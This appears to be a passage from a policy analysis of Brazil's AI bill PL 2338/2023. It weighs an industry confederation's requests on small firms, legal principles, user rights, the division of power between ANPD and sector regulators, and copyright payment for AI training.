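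The Senate text already provides for considerable special treatment of small firms. Article 67 directs sector regulators to set different criteria for AI systems from microenterprises, small companies and startups that help develop the national technology industry. Article 56 gives these firms priority access to regulatory sandboxes. Goudinho acknowledged such provisions but called them generic and dependent on later regulation.

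CNI could have pointed to a clearer gap in Article 67, which covers systems that small firms offer and so doesn't help a small factory that only buys AI. The article also leaves out medium-sized companies, which CNI listed among those the bill would hurt most.

Coalizão Direitos na Rede accepts a simpler preliminary assessment for small firms but wants them to meet the full duties for high-risk products. It argues that large groups could otherwise let startups develop risky systems under lighter rules and then buy the startups. Ending the lighter treatment on acquisition would solve much of this problem, but it would not protect people while the startup was still small.

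### Precaution and prevention

Article 3 lists "prevention, precaution and mitigation of risks and harms" among the law's principles. CNI called prevention and precaution environmental concepts. It wanted AI-specific principles instead of generic ones, in line with the OECD and with articles 218 and 219 of the Constitution, which deal with science, innovation and technological autonomy.

CNI treated prevention and precaution as the same idea. Prevention means acting against known risks, as a factory does when it puts a guard on a saw. The principle isn't limited to environmental law, since Brazil's data protection law also lists it. CNI's objection makes more sense for precaution, which means acting against dangers that are still unproven. The counterargument is that some AI harms are hard to prove in advance and hard to undo afterwards.

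Article 3 already includes much of what CNI wanted to add, such as inclusive growth, transparency, explainability, robustness and accountability, all of which appear in the OECD's AI principles. Article 219 does not clearly favour CNI, since Data Privacy Brasil cites it in support of data governance policies that protect fundamental rights.

Deleting the two words would not remove any forms or tests. It could still have a small effect, because article 51 lets regulators investigate high-risk systems when they suspect a company has violated the law's principles, and judges may use those principles to interpret vague articles.

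### User rights and lawsuits

CNI objected that the bill creates rights for users "without a focus on the relationship with the regulator", and expected this to lead to lawsuits. Pastl Pontes did not name any right he wanted removed. He may have meant that people should complain to a regulator before, or instead of, going to court. Article 11 allows both routes and lets groups sue collectively.

The rights in article 6, which are the most likely to cause disputes, already apply only to high-risk systems. Gomes rejected an amendment that would have restricted them further by making them depend on criteria such as technical feasibility and usefulness.

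FIEMG worried that people affected by lower-risk systems might lack protection, but considered the limit justified because human review of every automated decision would be expensive. It also noted that data protection law already lets people request a review of decisions based solely on automated processing of their personal data. Narrowing the AI bill would leave that right in place, and the Constitution also guarantees access to the courts.

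Data Privacy Brasil, by contrast, wanted broader regulation. It proposed a right to object to the use of one's personal data to train AI, and a right not to be manipulated by AI in ways that harm one's autonomy. The first is fairly easy to apply, at least before training begins. The second supports CNI's worry about litigation, since courts would have to distinguish persuasion from abusive manipulation.

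If CNI's main concern is lawsuits, article 37, which its slides do not mention, deserves more attention than the list of rights. The article shifts the burden of proof, which can decide who pays once a right such as the right to an explanation has led to a complaint.

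## The requests on regulators and on copyright

CNI also asked the special committee for a weaker central regulator and looser copyright rules. The Senate text already gives sector agencies much of the power CNI wanted for them, and a government bill of December 2025 keeps that arrangement. CNI's position differs more from the Senate text on copyright, because the text makes companies pay for the works they use to train AI.

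### Who would regulate what

Under article 46, ANPD issues general rules on AI and sector regulators issue specific ones. Article 47 gives ANPD full powers over activities that have no regulator of their own. The law professor Juliana Bonacorsi de Palma, in her 2025 legal opinion for Data Privacy Brasil, *Opinião legal sobre a coordenação regulatória no PL 2.338*, reads the general rules as binding on every regulator in the SIA. The division is not always clear, because the text gives ANPD and the sector regulators some of the same powers.

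Pastl Pontes complained of this lack of clarity in *Considerações Competitividade e Ecossistema*. He wanted the central authority only to coordinate, leaving technical rules and inspections to the bodies with the most expertise. He also wanted sector rules to prevail over general ones and companies to be protected from double penalties.

The biggest change from the Senate text would be the loss of ANPD's power to issue binding general rules.

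### A hospital monitor with two regulators

Anvisa, the health regulator, already controls which medical devices can go on sale, including hospital monitors that use AI to warn nurses when a patient is getting worse. Under the Senate text, it would also write the specific AI rules for these monitors, while ANPD would set general rules for all sectors. A factory that makes the monitors might have to describe the risk of a missed alarm twice, in two formats.

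Letting sector rules prevail, as CNI requests, would help if the two sets of rules conflicted, but it does not settle what happens when only one set contains a requirement. For example, ANPD might require makers to check that their systems work equally well on patients with darker skin, while Anvisa's rules did not mention skin colour. The factory could argue that Anvisa's rules prevail and the check is unnecessary. ANPD could reply that the rules do not conflict, so the factory must follow both.

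Double penalties also need a definition. If faulty software misses an alarm and exposes patients' records, each regulator's fine would punish a different failure. Two fines for not reporting the same incident would be much harder to defend. Even if the AI law gave ANPD no power to punish anyone, it could still fine the factory for the exposed records under data protection law.

Palma notes that offenders in Brazil are very unlikely to be caught and that regulators collect very little of the fines they impose. Double paperwork is therefore probably a bigger problem for factories than double fines.

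ANPD's work already overlaps in some areas with that of sectoral regulators. According to the law firm TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026), ANPD chose three companies for its own AI sandbox, whose first cycle began in March 2026. One makes a medical AI tool and another manages railway traffic, and both fields have their own regulators. The companies took part voluntarily, so the sandbox is evidence that ANPD and other regulators cover some of the same fields, but not that they give companies conflicting orders.

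Sector bodies have also acted without waiting for the law. In April 2025 Anatel published eight binding principles for telecoms companies that use AI, including to manage their networks. In February 2026 the Federal Council of Medicine adopted rules that leave the final decision to the doctor and ban AI systems from giving diagnoses directly to patients. The securities regulator, CVM, created a division in July 2026 whose tasks include guidelines on advanced computing.

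This is close to the sector-led regime that CNI wanted, but it doesn't resolve CNI's other complaint, that companies would face several competing sets of rules. The main argument for a central authority is that someone has to reconcile those rules.

### Ministries as regulators, or a central authority

Dora Kaufman, who researches the social effects of AI, made a case similar to CNI's at the hearing of 16 September 2025. According to Carneiro and Fernandes, she thought participants in earlier hearings had agreed that sector agencies should lead, but that this was not explicit in the bill's text. She wanted each agency to have the final word in its own field, and listed more than a dozen provisions to revise.

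Unlike CNI, Kaufman also had a plan for sectors without a regulator. Ministries would regulate them through new specialised departments. The SIA's members would elect one member to coordinate the system for two years, harmonise rules and share good practice. She argued that no central agency, including ANPD, could know enough about so many sectors.

The gap Kaufman wanted to fill affects manufacturers that have no sector regulator, such as a furniture factory that uses AI to screen job applicants. The factory would probably deal with ANPD under the Senate text and with a ministry, perhaps the labour ministry, under Kaufman's plan. Pastl Pontes did not say who would be responsible.

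While the bill was still in the Senate, ANPD (2024) argued that AI cuts across sectors and needs one body to harmonise the rules, and named itself as the most suitable one. ANPD had an interest in this conclusion because it was asking for more power, but Palma reached a similar conclusion through a more careful argument.

Palma agrees with Kaufman that a single "super agency" would lack the knowledge and the budget, and adds that companies could capture it. But she thinks a system of many regulators works only if a dedicated authority sets minimum rights and procedures for all of them and steps in where no regulator exists. She says this authority should not rank above the others. To prevent clashes, she proposes a shared agenda of planned AI rules, joint decisions and a procedure for resolving disputes.

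This seems a better answer to CNI's complaint than an authority that can only coordinate. If Anvisa and ANPD disagreed about the hospital monitor, a coordinator without powers could call a meeting but not end the dispute. Kaufman's plan has the same weakness, and its coordinator would change every two years and so struggle to build expertise. The plan's ministries would also need staff who understand AI, whereas ANPD already runs a sandbox.

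### The government's bill of December 2025

On 8 December 2025 the government sent Congress Message 1.845 with a separate bill to create the SIA. Marques Junior (2025), of the Brazilian Bar Institute (IAB), reproduced the bill and the ministers' reasons for it. The ministers wrote that the executive needed to propose how it would organise itself to carry out the duties in PL 2338/2023.

There is probably a constitutional reason too. Under the Constitution, only the president can introduce bills that create federal executive bodies, and courts have applied similar limits to bills that give such bodies new duties. PL 2338/2023 came from a senator, so a company fined under it could ask a court to strike down the SIA chapter. A bill from the president would reduce that risk and weaken one possible ground for a Supreme Court challenge by CNI.

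The bill meets CNI's requests only in part:

| CNI's request | Government's SIA bill |
|---|---|
| Central authority only coordinates | ANPD issues binding general rules and regulates activities that have no regulator |
| Sector bodies write technical rules and inspect | Yes, and they can also impose penalties |
| Sector rules prevail over general ones | No, sector rules must follow the general ones |
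| No double penalties | No ban, but regulators can sign coordination agreements and investigate jointly |

Some of the details help industry. ANPD must consult the other members of the SIA before it issues general rules, but their views are not binding. Regulators that add a high-risk use must consider the practical difficulties companies face and allow a transition period. Sector regulators are also to promote sandboxes, self-regulation and certification, all of which CNI had asked for.

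The bill would also create a council above the regulators, the CBIA, which CNI had not requested. It would bring together the heads of up to five ministries and of ANPD. The council would approve strategic guidelines for ANPD and the sector regulators, and could ask them to consider updating the high-risk list. Overall, the bill secures the role of the sector agencies but does little to adopt CNI's idea of a central authority without rule-making power.

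### What companies would owe for training

Under the bill's copyright rules, a company that trains a Portuguese-language assistant for factory mechanics on books and articles must provide a summary of protected works, but it can leave out trade secrets (article 62). The owner of a work can forbid its use under article 64, and the company owes payment under article 65 only if the owner has not forbidden it. Article 66 separately requires that AI systems not violate people's rights over their image and voice.

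A university could mine the same books for research under the exception in article 63, which also covers museums, public archives and libraries. Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024) reported that the exception requires a legitimate source, no commercial use and no harm to authors' rights. SENAI might qualify when it teaches or does basic research, but probably not when it develops a product for a paying manufacturer.

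The bill's definition of AI development could matter more to factories than anything CNI said about copyright. Article 62, as reproduced by Gandelman (2026), who chairs IAB's copyright commission, counts the "application" of AI systems as part of their development. Article 65 applies to any AI agent, a term that includes deployers. Read literally, the two articles could make a factory pay for loading a supplier's copyrighted repair manuals into an assistant it had bought. Legislators may not have intended that, and CNI could have asked them to rule it out.

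### CNI's warning and the business note

Pastl Pontes warned that restrictions on training could make Brazilian AI unviable and increase dependence on other countries. He asked for changes that would allow training on Brazilian works. The Senate text already allows this, subject to the owner's veto and payment, so his objection must be to one or both of those conditions. He did not say whether CNI would accept a lower payment or wanted none.

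The warning about dependence is plausible if foreign companies can train models abroad without paying and then sell them in Brazil, because Brazilian developers would bear a cost that their competitors avoid. If Brazil could collect payment from both groups, the disadvantage would mostly disappear.

But the warning barely applies to the machines in CNI's slides. A camera that detects drowsy drivers or a robot that recognises weeds is trained mainly on images that its maker can take or license. The copyright chapter matters much more for language models, which factories mostly buy rather than build.

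Business groups had already made the argument in more detail. Brasscom's *Por regras equilibradas de direitos autorais e pela competitividade do Brasil*, a note sent to senators on 3 December 2024, warned that developers would train fewer models in Brazil and in Brazilian Portuguese. It noted that Singapore and Japan broadly permit training on copyrighted works, and that the European Union permits it unless owners object by technical means. The signatories asked senators to remove the copyright rules and debate them separately, or to legalize training while letting owners opt out.

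CNI did not sign the note. The 22 organisations that did were many of them from farming and technology, and they included MBC and Assespro, which later sat on the same panel as CNI. CNI made a similar request eight months later, so its absence is not evidence that it disagreed, but the note is not a statement of its position.

The note also overstated one duty. It objected to having to disclose training datasets, but article 62, as the Senate passed it, requires only a summary.

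### The rights holders' case

Dalton Morato, of the reprographic rights association ABDR, wanted the special committee to keep the duty to pay and remove the exception for research. In his slides for the 2 September hearing, *Audiência Pública Projeto de Lei 2338/2023*, Morato (2025) based the duty on the Constitution, which gives authors the exclusive right to use their works and a right to monitor the money others make from those works.

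Morato argued against the exception by citing the three-step test in two treaties, the Berne Convention and the TRIPS agreement. Under this test, an exception to copyright must be limited to special cases, must not interfere with the normal exploitation of a work, and must not unreasonably harm its owner. Morato argued that article 63 fails all three parts because it covers too many institutions and uses, and that it would destroy any chance of a market for AI training licences in Brazil.

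That last claim goes too far, because commercial developers are the most likely buyers of licences and would still have to pay. He has a better point about institutions that use works for free to build something that competes with paying companies, although the ban on commercial use should prevent much of this. Morato also criticised the lack of an impact study to justify the exception, a criticism that also applies to CNI's warning about Brazilian AI.

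At the hearing of 10 September, transcribed in Câmara dos Deputados' *Audiência Pública Extraordinária*, Antônio Paulo da Silva Santos of the journalists' federation, Fenaj, demanded compulsory payment and full transparency about training data. In support, he said Brazilian journalism had lost 10,982 formal jobs between 2013 and 2023, a fall of 18%. Most of that decade came before generative AI was in wide use, so the figure shows how weak the profession already was rather than the effect of AI.

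João Brant, the government's secretary for digital policy, said AI systems should not kill the goose that lays the golden eggs, meaning the people who produce reliable information. This gives developers their own reason to support those people, but no single developer has much reason to pay them voluntarily, because its competitors would benefit too. That is a good argument for requiring payment by law, but it doesn't justify any particular price.

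Kaufman took the opposite view from Morato and warned that articles 62 to 66 could kill generative AI in Brazil. She said models need training in Portuguese to understand the country's culture, and that artists who object to AI also use it heavily.

### Opt-out, or payment when the system earns money

An electronic opt-out would let owners mark their works as unavailable for training, for example with a machine-readable signal on a website. Article 64 already lets owners refuse, so the main difference is that the Senate text would entitle owners to payment if they do nothing, while the business note's version would not.

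This would work well enough for a newspaper that controls its own site, but it would help much less for a novelist whose book is on a pirate site or has already been used to train a model. Owners would also need something like the summary in article 62 to find out whether developers had respected their choice.

Morato proposed a payment for the commercial use of AI outputs, on top of the payment for training. Congress could turn this into a compromise by having it replace the training payment. A startup would then owe nothing until its product earned money, which would address CNI's concern about viability while authors would still receive payment.

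It is hard to work out which authors to pay, because a model's answer rarely comes from one identifiable book. A collective fund could divide the money by an agreed formula, but authors whose works were used most might feel underpaid. Morato also suggested treating works as raw material, so that payments for them would generate tax credits. This would shift some of the companies' cost to taxpayers.

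The dispute was still open in August 2026. Senado Notícias' *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate* (2026) reported that Sérgio Branco of ITS Rio wanted transparency about training data but warned against requirements that discourage companies from developing models in Brazil. TozziniFreire attributed the delay in the Chamber partly to disagreement over sensitive provisions.

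### Brazilian systems and international standards

CNI asked for preference for systems developed in Brazil, regulatory symmetry, and alignment with international standards. These requests can be compatible, since the government could favour Brazilian suppliers when it gives grants or buys software and still hold them to the same technical tests as foreign ones. CNI listed the preference beside sandboxes and incentives for startups, which suggests it meant this kind of support.

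The requests would conflict if the preference limited what companies could buy, or if Brazil wrote its own tests to favour local firms. A preference can be a burden even in the public sector. Renan Gaya, of the federal government's digital secretariat, worried that article 69 would require every government AI system to help stimulate Brazilian AI, and wanted this to be a guideline so that it would not delay adoption. Goudinho, of IBM, asked for a clause against favouring particular technologies or suppliers, and for companies that follow international standards to be presumed compliant. Both changes would benefit IBM, and they might also benefit a factory that wants the best inspection camera regardless of where it comes from.

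CNI also did not define "developed in Brazil". The preference would do little to reduce dependence if it covered local firms' adaptations of foreign language models, but far fewer products would qualify if it excluded them.

The copyright request raises a similar problem. Free or cheaper training on Brazilian works would help foreign developers as well as local ones. Congress could limit this to Brazilian companies, but that would be hard to reconcile with regulatory symmetry.
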